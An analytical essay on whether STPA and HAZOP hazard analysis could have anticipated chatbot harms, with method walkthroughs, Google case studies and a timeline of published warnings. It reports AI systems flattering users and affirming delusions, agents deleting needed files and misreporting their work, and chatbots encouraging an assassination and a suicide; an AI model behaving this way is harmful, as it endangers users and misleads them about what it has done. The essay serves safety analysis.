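# Retrospective application of STPA and HAZOP to chatbot deployment incidents

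## How STPA and HAZOP look for hazards

In hazard analysis, safety engineers look for ways a system could cause harm before it does. Two standard methods are STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which examines how the parts of a system control one another, and HAZOP (hazard and operability study), in which a team works through a design using a fixed list of prompts. Engineers developed both methods around physical machinery, and chatbots have since caused different kinds of harm. Some users have come to depend on a chatbot so heavily that they neglect other people and the rest of their lives. Others have described a delusion to a chatbot, which agreed and helped them build on it. AI agents, models that can run commands as well as write text, have destroyed data their users needed. Applying STPA and HAZOP to these incidents retrospectively tests whether an analyst using either method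 would have identified the hazards beforehand.

There seems to be no published STPA or HAZOP study of chatbot deployment incidents, so any such analysis has to be reconstructed after the fact, which risks hindsight bias. To judge a reconstruction, readers need to know which steps each method requires and where the analyst has to rely on experience and imagination.

### STPA's four steps

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed STPA on the premise that accidents come from inadequate control as well as from broken parts. In their handbook for practitioners, Leveson and Thomas (2018) divide the analysis into four steps.

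The first step of STPA defines the purpose of the analysis. Stakeholders name the *losses* they will not accept, which may include deaths, injuries, damaged property, leaked information or a ruined reputation. The analyst then names the *hazards*, which are system states that will lead to one of those losses under worst-case conditions in the system's surroundings. STPA separates hazards from losses because designers control only some of the causes of an accident. At a nuclear power station, they cannot choose the wind or move the nearest town, but they can prevent a release of radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. A hazard must also be a state that nobody ever wants. "Aircraft closer together than the minimum separation" qualifies, but "aircraft in flight" does not, even though it precedes every mid-air collision, because aircraft must fly to be useful. Leveson and Thomas advise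 keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards, without naming components or using the word "unsafe". Inverting each hazard gives a constraint on the design, such as "aircraft must keep the minimum separation".

In the second step the analyst draws the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what controls what. Controllers go above the things they control, so control actions (commands, instructions, settings) run down the page and feedback runs up. In the handbook's aviation example, air traffic control is above the flight crew, the crew is above the aircraft's automation, and the automation is above the physical aircraft. Managers and regulators can go on the same diagram, because procedures and laws are also controls. An arrow means only that a channel exists. Pilots can still disobey an instruction, and a sensor can fail to send a reading.

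Deciding who controls whom takes some judgement. Leveson and Thomas reserve "control" for purposeful decisions in pursuit of a goal, so a pilot who declares an emergency triggers a response from air traffic control without controlling it. The arrows are harder to place for a chatbot, because the user instructs the model and the model's replies influence the user. Sometimes drawing the diagram is enough to expose a flaw, such as a controller that gets no feedback about something it has authority over.

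Every controller in the diagram also has a *process model*, which is its representation of the thing it controls. A person's process model is a mental model, and a machine's is a set of stored values. Accidents often start when the process model doesn't match reality, as when a driver believes the car is in Park but it is in Reverse.

The third step is the search for *unsafe control actions*. The analyst takes each control action in the diagram and looks for contexts in which it would lead to a hazard. There are four ways for this to happen:

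- The controller does not give the control action when safety requires it.
- The controller gives it in a context where it is dangerous, or gives too much of it, too little, or in the wrong direction.
- The controller gives it too early, too late or out of order.
- The control action stops too soon or goes on too long.

Leveson and Thomas call these four categories "provably complete". That may well be right as a matter of logic, but it covers only the types of unsafe control action, and an analyst can still miss the contexts that make an action unsafe. Whether an action is dangerous depends almost entirely on context. For example, "the brake controller applies the brakes" is harmless or fatal depending on whether the aircraft is landing or taking off. Engineers would never have designed in a control action that was dangerous in every context.

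The context in each entry must describe the true state of the world, not what the controller believes it to be, because a mistaken process model is a cause, and causes belong to step four. The analyst also records an entry where a safeguard already exists, because STPA is a worst-case method that assigns no probabilities and does not rely on the safeguard working.

In the fourth step the analyst writes *loss scenarios*, which explain how a hazard could arise. Some scenarios explain why a controller gives an unsafe control action. The controller may have failed, its decision rules may be flawed, another controller may have sent it an unsafe instruction, or its process model may be wrong. A process model goes wrong when feedback is false, late or missing, when the controller misreads or ignores it, or when the designers never provided it. In one of the handbook's scenarios, an aircraft has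 just touched down and its wheels briefly stop turning as the anti-skid system pulses the brakes. The sensor correctly reports a wheel speed of zero, but the automatic brake controller interprets this to mean that the aircraft has stopped, and withholds braking.

In other scenarios, a correct command has no effect because, for example, the actuator fails, or the brakes grip but the aircraft still slides on a wet runway. According to Leveson and Thomas, the most common mistake at this stage is to list single causes, such as "sensor failure" or "loss of power", instead of describing how causes combine in a connected story.

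### A train door, from loss to scenario

In a chapter of *An STPA Primer* (2013), Thomas analyses the controller that opens and closes the doors of a subway train. The example is small enough to follow from start to finish.

The loss is injury or death, for instance when a passenger falls out of the train. Thomas names three hazards: the doors close on a person in the doorway; the doors open while the train is moving or away from a station; and passengers and staff cannot get out in an emergency.

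The control structure has a door controller at the top and the doors at the bottom. An actuator carries commands down, and sensors carry feedback up. The controller has four commands: open, stop opening, close, and stop closing. Its process model contains the four variables it needs to use these commands safely: whether anything blocks the doorway, whether the train is moving, whether the train is lined up with a platform, and whether there is an emergency.

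For step three Thomas takes the command to open the doors and goes through the combinations of values that the variables can have. He gets these results:

| How the command goes wrong | Context | Resulting hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Controller does not give it | Train stands at a platform with a person caught in the doorway | Doors close on a person |
| Controller does not give it | Train stands still in an emergency | Passengers cannot get out |
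| Controller gives it | Train is moving, with or without an emergency | Doors open on a moving train |
| Controller gives it | Train stands still away from a platform, with no emergency | Doors open away from a station |
| Controller gives it too late | More than a set number of seconds after the train stops in an emergency | Passengers cannot get out |

The fourth type of unsafe control action does not apply here because "stop opening" is a separate command with its own analysis. Each row converts directly into a requirement, such as a maximum delay before the doors open in an emergency.

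One row covers a fire that breaks out while the train is moving. Opening the doors may throw people onto the track, and keeping them shut may leave them in the smoke, so no rule for the door controller resolves the problem. Thomas looks beyond the controller, to a passage into the next carriage and to brakes that come on automatically. This is a fair illustration of what a system-level method is for, because an engineer who looked only at the door would have had to choose between two bad options.

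Thomas's list of sensors can be used to illustrate step four. The door has a light curtain and a force sensor, the train has three speed sensors and a platform sensor on each side, and there are detectors for fire, smoke and toxic gas. The following scenarios are based on that list but do not come from the primer. In each, the train is standing still in an emergency and the doors stay shut. In the first, a faulty speed sensor reports a slow crawl, so the process model holds the value "moving" and the controller does not open the doors. In the second, nothing is faulty. Water enters a tunnel and the train stops, but there is no detector for water, so the process model still holds the value "no emergency" and the controller keeps the doors shut, as its software specifies. In the third, the controller gives the command to open the doors, but the door motor has no power.

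Reviewing the sensor list can also reveal a missing hazard. For example, the software might count the train as lined up whenever either platform sensor detects a platform, then open the doors on both sides, half of them onto the track. None of Thomas's three hazards quite covers this, because the train is standing still in a station. Leveson and Thomas say that an unsafe control action that traces back to no hazard suggests that one is missing, and that the analyst should add it.

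The table followed almost mechanically from the four variables, but the analyst had to know that tunnels flood to come up with the flooded tunnel. Leveson writes in *An STPA Primer* that finding causes takes the most thought and prior experience and comes with the least guidance, and that Thomas's tables are complete only for the conditions the engineers chose to consider. If the engineers had left "emergency" out of the process model, two of the five rows above would be missing, and nothing in the table would show the gap. Much of the argument about chatbots depends on whether anyone would have included the right conditions.

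### HAZOP and its guide words

Engineers at the British company ICI developed HAZOP, the older of the two methods, in the 1960s for chemical plants. It suits them well because a plant is largely vessels joined by pipes, and someone has decided what should flow through each pipe, how fast and at what temperature. Departures from those decisions are a natural place to look for hazards.

The international standard for HAZOP is IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), which most practitioners call IEC 61882. It describes a team from several disciplines that goes through a design systematically under a study leader. The team looks for risks to people and the environment, and for operability problems, such as a product that comes out wrong. IEC presents the technique as an orderly way to stimulate the participants' imagination, and as a supplement to codes of practice and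 sound design.

Before the meeting, someone divides the design into *nodes*, sections small enough to discuss one at a time, such as the pipe between a pump and a tank. Each node has a *design intent*, a statement of what it is supposed to do, and a set of *parameters*, such as flow, pressure and temperature. Terms vary: Primatech, a firm that trains HAZOP leaders, notes that the 2001 edition of the standard used "part" for node and "element" or "characteristic" for parameter. The team then combines each parameter with a *guide word*, and each combination that makes sense is a *deviation* to discuss. The standard has seven basic guide words and four more for timing and sequence. Risky Thinking's *Guide Words*, a software vendor's help page, sets out all eleven with their meanings, and the right-hand column here applies them to flow in a pipe:

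| Guide word | Meaning | Flow in a pipe |
|---|---|---|
| NO or NOT | Complete negation of the intent | No flow |
| MORE | Quantitative increase | High flow |
| LESS | Quantitative decrease | Low flow |
| AS WELL AS | Something happens in addition to the intent | An impurity travels with the liquid |
| PART OF | Only some of the intent happens | One ingredient of a mixture is missing |
| REVERSE | Logical opposite of the intent | Liquid runs backwards |
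| OTHER THAN | Complete substitution | The wrong liquid flows |
| EARLY, LATE | Wrong by the clock | Flow starts at the wrong time |
| BEFORE, AFTER | Wrong in the sequence | Flow starts at the wrong step |

Some combinations of guide word and parameter don't make sense. For example, a matrix of common deviations in a University of Idaho online textbook includes high and low temperature but not reverse temperature. The team can take one parameter and go through the guide words, or take one guide word and go through the parameters. The standard has a flow chart for each order.

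For every deviation that could really happen, the team fills in a row of a worksheet: what might cause it, what would follow, what safeguard already exists, and what action somebody should take. Suppose that a pump sends cooling water through a pipe to the jacket of a reactor, a vessel in which two chemicals react and give off heat. The design intent is a steady ten cubic metres of water an hour for as long as the reaction runs. Part of the worksheet for this invented pipe might read:

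| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NO flow | Pump stops; valve left shut after maintenance | Reactor overheats and pressure rises, perhaps to bursting | High-temperature alarm | Add a trip that cuts the chemical feed when the water stops |
| LESS flow | Dirt in the strainer | Temperature creeps up over hours | High-temperature alarm | Fit a flow meter with its own alarm |
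| MORE flow | Control valve sticks open | Reaction stalls, unreacted chemicals build up, then react all at once when the vessel warms | None | Cut the feed at low temperature too |
| REVERSE flow | Pump stops while pressure in the jacket is high | Hot water runs back into a supply that other vessels share | None | Fit a non-return valve |

The third row shows why HAZOP's tedious procedure is worthwhile. Too much cooling sounds harmless, and a team without the guide word MORE on its list might never have discussed it. The table also shows how much HAZOP depends on the participants' expertise. The guide word prompts the team to consider "more flow", but a chemist has to explain why that would be dangerous.

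HAZOP needs a fairly finished design. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, places it at the detailed design stage, shortly before the design is frozen. STPA can begin with a sketch, for which Leveson and Thomas require only one controller, one control action and one controlled process.

Both methods can be used outside the industries they came from. IEC's worked examples of HAZOP include an automatic train protection system, an emergency plan and a procedure for sounding horns in a train yard, so a HAZOP team can study people's actions as well as the flow in pipes. Researchers have also adapted HAZOP for software. SHARD, developed at the University of York in the 1990s, replaces the guide words with prompts that suit data passing between programs: omission, commission, early, late and wrong value. HAZOP-UML, from Jérémie Guiochet and colleagues in Toulouse, applies guide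 words to UML diagrams, the standard drawings of how users and software interact.

### Harm without a departure from intent

STPA and HAZOP differ mainly in where the search begins. A HAZOP team starts from the design intent and looks for departures from it. An STPA analyst starts from the loss and works back, so the search includes cases where every part works as intended but the combination causes harm.

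Leveson and Thomas describe a case from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off, as cars do on a ferry. The devices worked as designed, so the cars could not drive off at the dock, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. If the design intent is "disable the car when it moves with the engine off", there was no deviation for HAZOP to find. An STPA analyst would ask in which contexts disabling the car leads to a loss, and would have a reasonable chance of thinking of a ferry, or at least of a car being towed.

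The distinction is less sharp than this suggests. Leveson and Thomas also cite the Mars Polar Lander, whose software shut down the descent engines forty metres above the surface because the landing legs had produced a false touchdown signal as they unfolded. Engineers expected such signals, but nobody had put them in the software's requirements. A HAZOP team could have found this hazard with the guide word AS WELL AS, since the sensor signals something else as well as touchdown. A team could even find the ferry problem if it wrote a broader intent, such as "stop thieves and nobody else from driving the car away". What a HAZOP finds depends heavily on how the team words the intent, and a narrow technical wording will hide the harms that come from a product working as specified.

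Leveson and Thomas claim that STPA is better than HAZOP and other older methods. They write that, in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the scenarios the older methods found, plus many more, at lower cost. This claim deserves some caution because they developed and teach STPA, and the evidence they cite consists of presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops. The two methods do start from different points, but that does not establish that an STPA analyst would have caught any particular hazard that a HAZOP team would have missed.

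A related method, CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), is for accidents that have already happened. Google uses both methods on its own software and describes CAST as retrospective and STPA as forward-looking. STPA is the one to test here, even though the chatbot incidents are in the past, because the question is what an analyst could have written down before they happened.

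## The case that the methods would have found these hazards

Most people who think an analyst could have found the chatbot hazards in advance come from system safety, the branch of engineering that produced STPA. They treat safety as an emergent property, one that belongs to the whole system rather than to any single part. On this view, a company that tests its model thoroughly has tested only one component, and the hazards may lie in how the model, the product around it and the user affect each other.

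*A new approach to software safety using STPA* (Thomas, 2017) illustrates the idea with the crash of an Airbus A320. Software on the A320 prevents the thrust reversers, which help slow the plane after landing, from deploying in the air. The software registered a landing only when there was at least 6.3 tons of weight on each main landing-gear strut and the wheel speed was at least 72 knots. It would have passed a test against its specification, but in one unusual landing it kept the reversers shut for nine seconds after touchdown, and the pilots could not override it. The plane overran the runway and caught fire.

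Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, make the same argument about AI, objecting that existing methods examine a dataset, a model or a single interaction in isolation. One of their examples is a model under development in the Netherlands that warns doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in premature babies. An auditor could find the alerts acceptably accurate, but a doctor who trusts them too much could still misdiagnose a baby. An analyst would find this hazard only by considering the model and the doctor together.

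People often call harm caused by software an "unintended consequence". Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) object to the phrase in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, arguing that it means only that nobody anticipated the problem, not that nobody could have. AI companies do not seem to have looked for hazards very methodically. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) found that their safety frameworks mention expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasts, but describe no systematic way of identifying hazards.

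For chatbots, the argument implies that many ordinary tests are too short and too narrow. Grading the model's reply to a single message can show whether it agrees with an obviously delusional claim, but not what happens when a person returns every night for a month to an app that remembers their previous conversations. The argument is convincing about where to look, but there is less published evidence on whether an analyst who looked there would have recognised the danger.

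### A control structure for a chatbot

To test the argument on chatbots, an analyst needs a control structure. The one below is a reconstruction. To limit hindsight, it includes only features a company would know about in its own product before release.

The five controllers are the developer, the operator, the product interface, the model and the user. The developer trains the model, and the operator, often the same company, builds a product around it. The product interface is the app or website and the ordinary software behind it. Below the model are the files and accounts it can change.

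| Controller | Control actions | Feedback | Process model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains and updates the model; releases or withdraws a version; sets rules for operators | Test results, users' ratings, usage figures, incident reports | What users want, and how the model behaves with them |
| Operator | Writes the model's standing instructions; turns memory and tools on or off; sets age and usage limits | Subscriptions, usage figures, complaints | Who the users are and what they use the product for |
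| Product interface | Passes messages and saved notes to the model; shows reminders; asks the user to confirm a command; ends a session | Clicks, session times, the model's output | Stored values for settings, permissions and session length |
| Model | Replies or declines; saves a note to memory; runs commands on files | The user's messages, saved notes, the output of commands | Whatever the text it receives implies about the user and the files |
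| User | Gives instructions; approves commands; rates replies; ends or resumes a session | The model's replies, including its reports on its own work | What the model is, what it knows and what it has just done |

Many chatbots let users rate replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a developer can train the next version of the model to produce replies that earn better ratings. The ratings are then feedback from users, at the bottom of this structure, to the developer at the top, and the training is a control action on the model. The developer's process model includes the assumption that people give good ratings to replies that serve them well. This is often true, but a rating records how a reply struck someone at the moment of reading, and people tend to like agreement. Training on ratings can therefore increase sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users regardless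 of the facts. An STPA analyst would ask what feedback the developer gets about how users are doing weeks later. In this structure, the developer gets only incident reports and complaints that an operator passes on, and those usually arrive after the harm.

The product's memory feature saves short notes, such as "the user is a vegetarian", and adds them to the text that the model receives in later sessions. If a user says that his neighbours are spying on him, and the note records this as a fact, the model begins the next conversation with a false process model. With memory off, the model cannot distinguish a user's first visit from the fortieth. The interface has the session times, but they reach the model only if somebody has designed a channel for them.

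Tools let the model act outside the conversation. When a user asks it to tidy a folder, the model turns the request into commands, the computer runs them, and the model reports the result. The user learns about the files from the same controller that changed them. If the model has misidentified the folder, its report will probably repeat the mistake. The user has no second source unless the interface provides one, such as a list of the files shown before the model deletes them.

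The user is both a controller in this structure and the person harmed. Pilots also control a system that can harm them, but flying does not usually impair their judgement, while long conversations with a chatbot may impair a user's. A user whose delusion a chatbot has encouraged has a badly wrong process model, but also has the most direct power to end the session. A safeguard that relies on users to notice the problem and close the app therefore depends on judgement that the hazard has impaired. By contrast, a user whose files an agent is deleting can still think clearly, and can stop the agent if they find out in time.

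It is harder to decide whether the model also controls the user. Rismani and colleagues met this problem in their own cases. They write that an AI assistant is a controlled process when a person uses it as an aid, but in effect becomes a controller when an organisation requires the person to follow its output. They advise analysts to let the roles depend on context. For a chatbot, this means drawing the model's reply twice, once as feedback on the user's instruction and once as a possible control action on what the user believes and does. Even though nobody requires it, a user who consults a chatbot about every decision and follows its answers makes it a controller in practice.

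Leveson and Thomas hold that control must be purposeful. An analyst who insisted on this might decide that a chatbot has no purposes and leave the arrow from the model to the user out of the STPA diagram. The diagram would still look tidy, but it would lack the most important relationship, and the analyst would have no control action to examine as a possible cause of users' delusions or dependence.

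### The same product as HAZOP nodes

A HAZOP team would divide the same product into nodes. Most nodes in this reconstruction are links between controllers, and these links correspond to the pipes in a chemical plant.

| Node | Design intent | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Reply from model to user | Give accurate help with what the user asked | Agreement, warmth, certainty, accuracy |
| Session | Last as long as the user's task requires | Length, frequency, time of day |
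| Memory | Bring relevant facts from earlier sessions into this one | Amount, accuracy, age |
| Command from model to files | Make the change that the user asked for and no other | Scope, permission, reversibility, timing |
| Rating from user to developer | Show which replies served users well | Number, delay, how well raters represent all users |
| Model update | Improve the model without harming existing users | Size of the change, speed of release, extent of testing |

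Some of these parameters are much easier to use than others. "MORE scope" for a command means the model changes more files than the user intended, and the user's instruction defines the intended scope at least roughly. "MORE agreement" is harder to apply, because nobody specifies how much agreement a conversation should have the way an engineer specifies ten cubic metres of water an hour. The guide word could still help, because agreement sounds as harmless as extra cooling water did in the reactor example, and the team would have to discuss how there could be too much of it.

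That discussion happens only if agreement is on the list of parameters. A team of software engineers might well have listed accuracy, response time and cost, then completed a thorough HAZOP without mentioning agreement or warmth. Researchers have adapted HAZOP to ethical hazards in a version called EHAZOP, so a team could include social parameters if it thought of them. More fundamentally, critics object that open-ended conversation has no design intent definite enough for a team to measure departures from it.

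### What STPA has produced on AI systems

Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on three AI systems and used what they learned to write a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). The systems were the sepsis alarm, a program under development in Canada that learns how much insulin each diabetic patient needs and doses the patient automatically, and text-to-image software that artists use to make storyboards for videos. The lead author carried out all three analyses. The sepsis analysis drew on a preliminary meeting with the developers and a published paper, and the insulin analysis drew on monthly meetings with two researchers over eight months. Only the storyboard case included a formal study of participants, with eight interviews and a workshop for fifteen people.

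Their lists include losses other than death and injury, such as comfort and autonomy in the insulin case and creativity and diversity in the storyboard case. This matters for dependence, because an analyst who could record only deaths and injuries could not count a user's lapsed friendships as a loss. Standard STPA allows such losses, and Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* covers emergent properties other than safety.

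Two kinds of loss scenario from the study fit chatbots closely. In one, the user misunderstands what the system can do. Trained specialists operate most traditional safety-critical software, whereas AI tools often go to people who do not know the tools' limits. In the other, the developer retrains or updates the model, or people find new uses for it, and the safeguards no longer suit it. Rismani and colleagues present this second scenario as an addition to STPA, which analysts have usually applied to systems with fixed capabilities. The study first appeared in October 2024, but the current text is a revision that cites OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5, so the passage on updates is weak evidence of what the authors had anticipated in 2024.

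They claim four benefits for PHASE:

- Analysts can detect hazards at the level of the whole system, including those that build up from separate small problems.
- Analysts can take account of social factors and of harms that are social rather than physical.
- Analysts can trace a harm to the people able to prevent it. In the sepsis case, for instance, they could ask whether a misdiagnosis began with a gap in the training data, a flaw in the model or a doctor's misunderstanding.
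- Analysts can keep the analysis current as the model and its uses change.

The study makes a reasonable case that PHASE allows each of these, but it did not compare the hazards on its lists with any record of later incidents. The lead author checked the hazards against published research and with experts, and the co-authors reviewed the analyses. A trial by students on a graduate course helped the researchers refine the guideline. No separate team repeated the three analyses. Rismani and colleagues recommend that several analysts work on the same system and compare lists, because each analyst's values and assumptions affect the result.

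They also acknowledge STPA's weaknesses. None of their cases involved an AI agent. More seriously for chatbots, they say that describing every interaction as control and feedback limits how well analysts can capture social influence. A flattering chatbot's effect on a lonely user can fairly be called social influence.

Hong and colleagues studied a system much closer to a chatbot, an assistant inside ChatGPT that recommends hiking trails. Their paper, first published in February 2025, analyses it with a modified STPA. They included indirect stakeholders, such as local businesses, and had GPT-4o suggest entries at each step for a person to review. They derived 145 losses from 20 stakeholders and 1,159 hazards from those losses, then merged the hazards into 50. Analysing all the losses took GPT-4o a few minutes and cost less than two dollars.

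Some of the hazards are good finds, such as the assistant recommending a trail in dangerous conditions or in an ecologically sensitive area, which Hong and colleagues say they would not have thought of without the procedure. Others, such as the lack of a central dashboard, are missing safeguards, whereas Leveson and Thomas require a hazard to be a dangerous state of the system. A list of 1,159 hazards has a good chance of containing something that resembles any later incident, but it is too long for a product team to act on. Hong and colleagues admit that the analysis soon became unmanageable.

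They then examined one control action in detail, the decision by data scientists to change the model or its instructions. One unsafe version of this action is upgrading the model without first analysing it thoroughly. In the loss scenario, the data scientists rely too heavily on the new version's improvements and do not check how it works with the rest of the system. This plausibly describes how a chatbot update could go wrong, and it was in print by February 2025. But the only harms linked to it are unstable operation and dissatisfied users. An update that made the model more sycophantic might please users and would not count as either harm. The authors devised the example themselves and report no outside check of it.

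*Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems* (Charnetzki and Pomales, 2025) describes a study that MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, did for the US Defense Department. It cites David Schulker's 2024 work at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which proposed STPA for software built on language models. The study examines a model that looks up documents before it answers, in a fictional setting where analysts use it for intelligence work. In the paper's diagram, the human user appears at both ends, first entering a query and then acting on the system's output.

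They reduced the hazards to six scenarios, which they call critical:

- A malicious user succeeds in generating malicious content.
- A user does something with the system that nobody has authorised.
- The system produces unacceptable content in response to a harmless request.
- The system produces poor output and nobody notices.
- The user notices poor output but cannot correct it.
- The user relies on the system too much or too little.

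Over-reliance is on a published list of hazards for language models. Charnetzki and Pomales also suggest tests for each scenario, and these support the system-safety argument quite well. They propose standard benchmarks of the model for malicious content and poor output, but only tests with users for over-reliance, because no benchmark of the model alone could measure it.

Even so, this was not much of a prediction, because the slides date from September 2025 and their hazards came partly from existing literature, including a study of real incidents. Over-reliance in the slides means things like analysts losing skills that the system has taken over, which is different from a person talking to a chatbot instead of friends. The slides also describe starting from a blank page as very difficult and slow, even for AI specialists. That counts against the claim that STPA would have led an ordinary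 product team to the right hazards.

### Google's outage and the parade

The best evidence that STPA works on software comes from Google, which first used it in 2020. That evidence doesn't involve chatbots, but Google's systems, like chatbots, can cause harm without anything breaking.

Tim Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss of Google describe one such case in *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (USENIX, 2024). Google gives its internal services quotas of computing resources. A program called the quota rightsizer monitors each service's usage and reduces the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its quota. In STPA terms, the rightsizer is a controller and "reduce the quota" is a control action. This action is unsafe when the new quota is lower than the service needs.

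Google's engineers had put a lot of effort into the rightsizer's logic but understood the feedback it received less well. The figure for current usage came from several data collectors and a complicated calculation. If that figure was too low, the rightsizer would work as designed and still give the service too few resources.

In 2021 this happened to a critical service. The rightsizer received an incorrect usage figure and calculated a quota far below what the service was using. Google's system delayed such reductions for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but the designers had not included a message to warn anyone that one was pending. Nobody intervened, the reduction took effect, and a significant outage followed. Holthaus, in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, describes what appears to be the same outage and gives the delay as 30 days. He writes that there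 were indicators of the coming change, but no engineer was monitoring them.

In much the same way, a developer that trains on thumbs-up ratings can have an excellent training procedure and still get a worse model if the ratings are a poor measure of whether replies help people. An important difference is that Google could check the rightsizer's figure against what the service was using, while a developer has no such reference figure for a user's well-being.

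The USENIX article also shows how easily hindsight enters this kind of evidence. Falzone and Sloss present the STPA reasoning before the incident, so the analysis reads like a forecast, but they already knew about the outage and do not claim that anyone had analysed the rightsizer before it happened. An often-cited result from Google's 2021 pilot study has a similar problem. According to Mylius, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose early discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This may well be true, but it is a judgement about what would have happened, made by people who knew which incidents had occurred.

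An analysis of Google Maps is better evidence, because it came before anything had gone wrong. In the Google podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, the engineer Theo Klein describes a planned system for adding road closures to the map. The system would receive a file of current closures, compare it with the previous file, and add whatever was new. The design looked simple, and reviewers had approved it. Klein asked the developers for an hour and a half to try STPA, and together they found about three gaps.

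One of the gaps shows how the method works. The loss was that drivers would lose trust in the map, for example if it sent them across a parade route. The unsafe control action was failing to add a closure that should be on the map. The group then asked how that could happen. In one scenario, a closure appears in the second file, but the attempt to add it to the map fails. When the third file arrives, the system compares it with the second, finds the closure in both, and does nothing, so the closure never reaches the map. The system's process model treated the previous file as an accurate record of the map, and nothing in the design corrected it. Klein, Holthaus and Barroso (2025), in *STPA for Software Systems*, stress that no component failed and that each one operated as designed. Their revised diagram adds feedback from the map.

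After further sessions, the team had found seven design flaws in total and examined roughly 20 per cent of the control structure. Finding and fixing the flaws took about 27 hours of engineers' time (26 in the 2025 slides). The fixes were quick because they only meant rewriting a design document. This is a good result for the time spent, and since reviewers had already approved the design, STPA seems to have added something. The comparison with that review is loose, though, because programmers already know that an attempt to save data can fail, and five engineers who spent the same time on the design without STPA might have found the same flaws.

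Google's other figures are impressive but hard to assess from outside. Falzone and Sloss report hundreds of scenarios, with each analysis taking some engineer-weeks. Klein, Barroso and Holthaus say in *STPA for Software Workshop* that Barroso has applied STPA and a related method to dozens of critical systems over five years. In the Google podcast, Jeffrey Snover says that the most common finding is broken feedback, and the next most common is that nobody can tell the analyst what the system is for. A company that makes a companion chatbot might also struggle to answer, since the purpose could be to comfort lonely people or to keep them subscribed.

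STPA also depends on skilled people. Holthaus says that a typical control structure at Google has 10 to 15 boxes, so the chatbot structure above is a manageable size. But he found that people struggled to learn to draw a useful control structure in a two-day course. Most people who attended Google's later three-day workshop liked it but did not then try STPA on their own systems. The successes therefore show what experienced facilitators can do with cooperative engineers. A chatbot company without such a facilitator might have got much less out of STPA.

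No one independent seems to have checked these results. Google's engineers report on Google's systems, and outsiders cannot see the designs. John Thomas, who helped write the handbook, also co-wrote Google's report on the 2021 pilot. In March 2026 he taught a workshop with two of Google's staff (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026, *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*). Even the US Federal Aviation Administration's report on the method, *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024), has him as its first author. The inventors of a method are often the first to evaluate it, and their results may be right. But there seems to be no blind test on a chatbot, in which analysts receive a product's design without knowing about the incidents that followed.

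## The case that the hazards were known and not acted on

One view of the incidents is that researchers and at least one developer had already described the hazards in print, but nobody was responsible for acting on them. If so, an STPA or HAZOP team would mostly have told companies what they could already have read, and a blind test of whether analysts can find a chatbot's hazards from its design would test the wrong thing. The strength of this argument depends on how specific the warnings were and what companies did with them.

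### Warnings in print

The earliest warnings were about dependence. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, says that people may trust a human-like chatbot too much, or expect empathy from it, even when they know it is a machine. In the paper's invented example, an anxious user asks for a therapist or a friend, and the model claims to be fully qualified. This is closer to misplaced trust than to dependence. The paper uses the phrase "addictive applications" in a passage on privacy, about what companies might build if they captured users' thoughts and emotions.

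OpenAI gave a more pointed warning about its own product in August 2024. The *GPT-4o System Card*, its safety report on a new model, has a section on emotional reliance. During early testing, OpenAI had seen people use language that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these cases looked benign, but added that users might come to need less human company, which could help lonely people but harm healthy relationships. It also said that a model that remembers personal details could make people dependent on it. The general press covered the warning in stories such as *OpenAI safety researchers warn of GPT-4o's emotional impact*, so managers elsewhere in the industry had a fair chance of seeing it.

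The clearest early warning about delusions came from the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard, in an August 2023 editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. According to PsyPost's *ChatGPT psychosis*, he argued that talking to something that seems alive, but that the user knows is a machine, could trigger psychosis in predisposed people, especially if it confirmed their far-fetched ideas. There were no verified cases at the time, so he made up examples, such as a user who believes that a foreign intelligence agency is spying on him through the chatbot. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he describes the idea as a gut feeling he had after trying chatbots himself. His 2025 follow-up, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions*, is subtitled "From Guesswork to Emerging Cases".

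By 2023, the technical literature had also documented the agreeable behaviour that worried Østergaard. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a paper on the ethics of human-like AI, credits Sharma and colleagues (2023) with describing how models affirm false beliefs to stay agreeable.

By September 2024, some of the predicted hazards had already occurred. *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots*, a MITRE report by Stanley and Lettie (2024), started from a public database of AI incidents. They found 135 entries that mentioned chatbots or language models, and kept 52 in which the system's output had led to harm or could have done so. One of their ten risk categories, "Forms emotional bonds", includes chatbots that affirm destructive thoughts. Their examples are a companion chatbot called Replika, which encouraged a user to assassinate the Queen of England, for which he went to prison,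 and a chatbot called Eliza, which encouraged a man to take his own life. The category also includes over-reliance and addiction, which Stanley and Lettie took from a separate report because it was not in the database.

| Date | Source | Harm described | How specific | Requirement, test or owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Weidinger and colleagues | Too much trust in human-like chatbots | Names a cause, but no product or group of users | None; a call for further analysis |
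| August 2023 | Østergaard | Delusions in predisposed people | Names the people at risk, the cause and sample delusions | None for developers; advice to clinicians |
| 2023 | Sharma and colleagues | Models affirm false beliefs | Names the model's behaviour, but no group of users at risk | None that bound a developer |
| August 2024 | OpenAI | Emotional reliance | Names its own product, the features involved and users' words | None; an intention to study further |
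| September 2024 | Stanley and Lettie | Emotional bonds, addiction, support for destructive thoughts | Names past incidents and products | A procedure for writing requirements; no owner |

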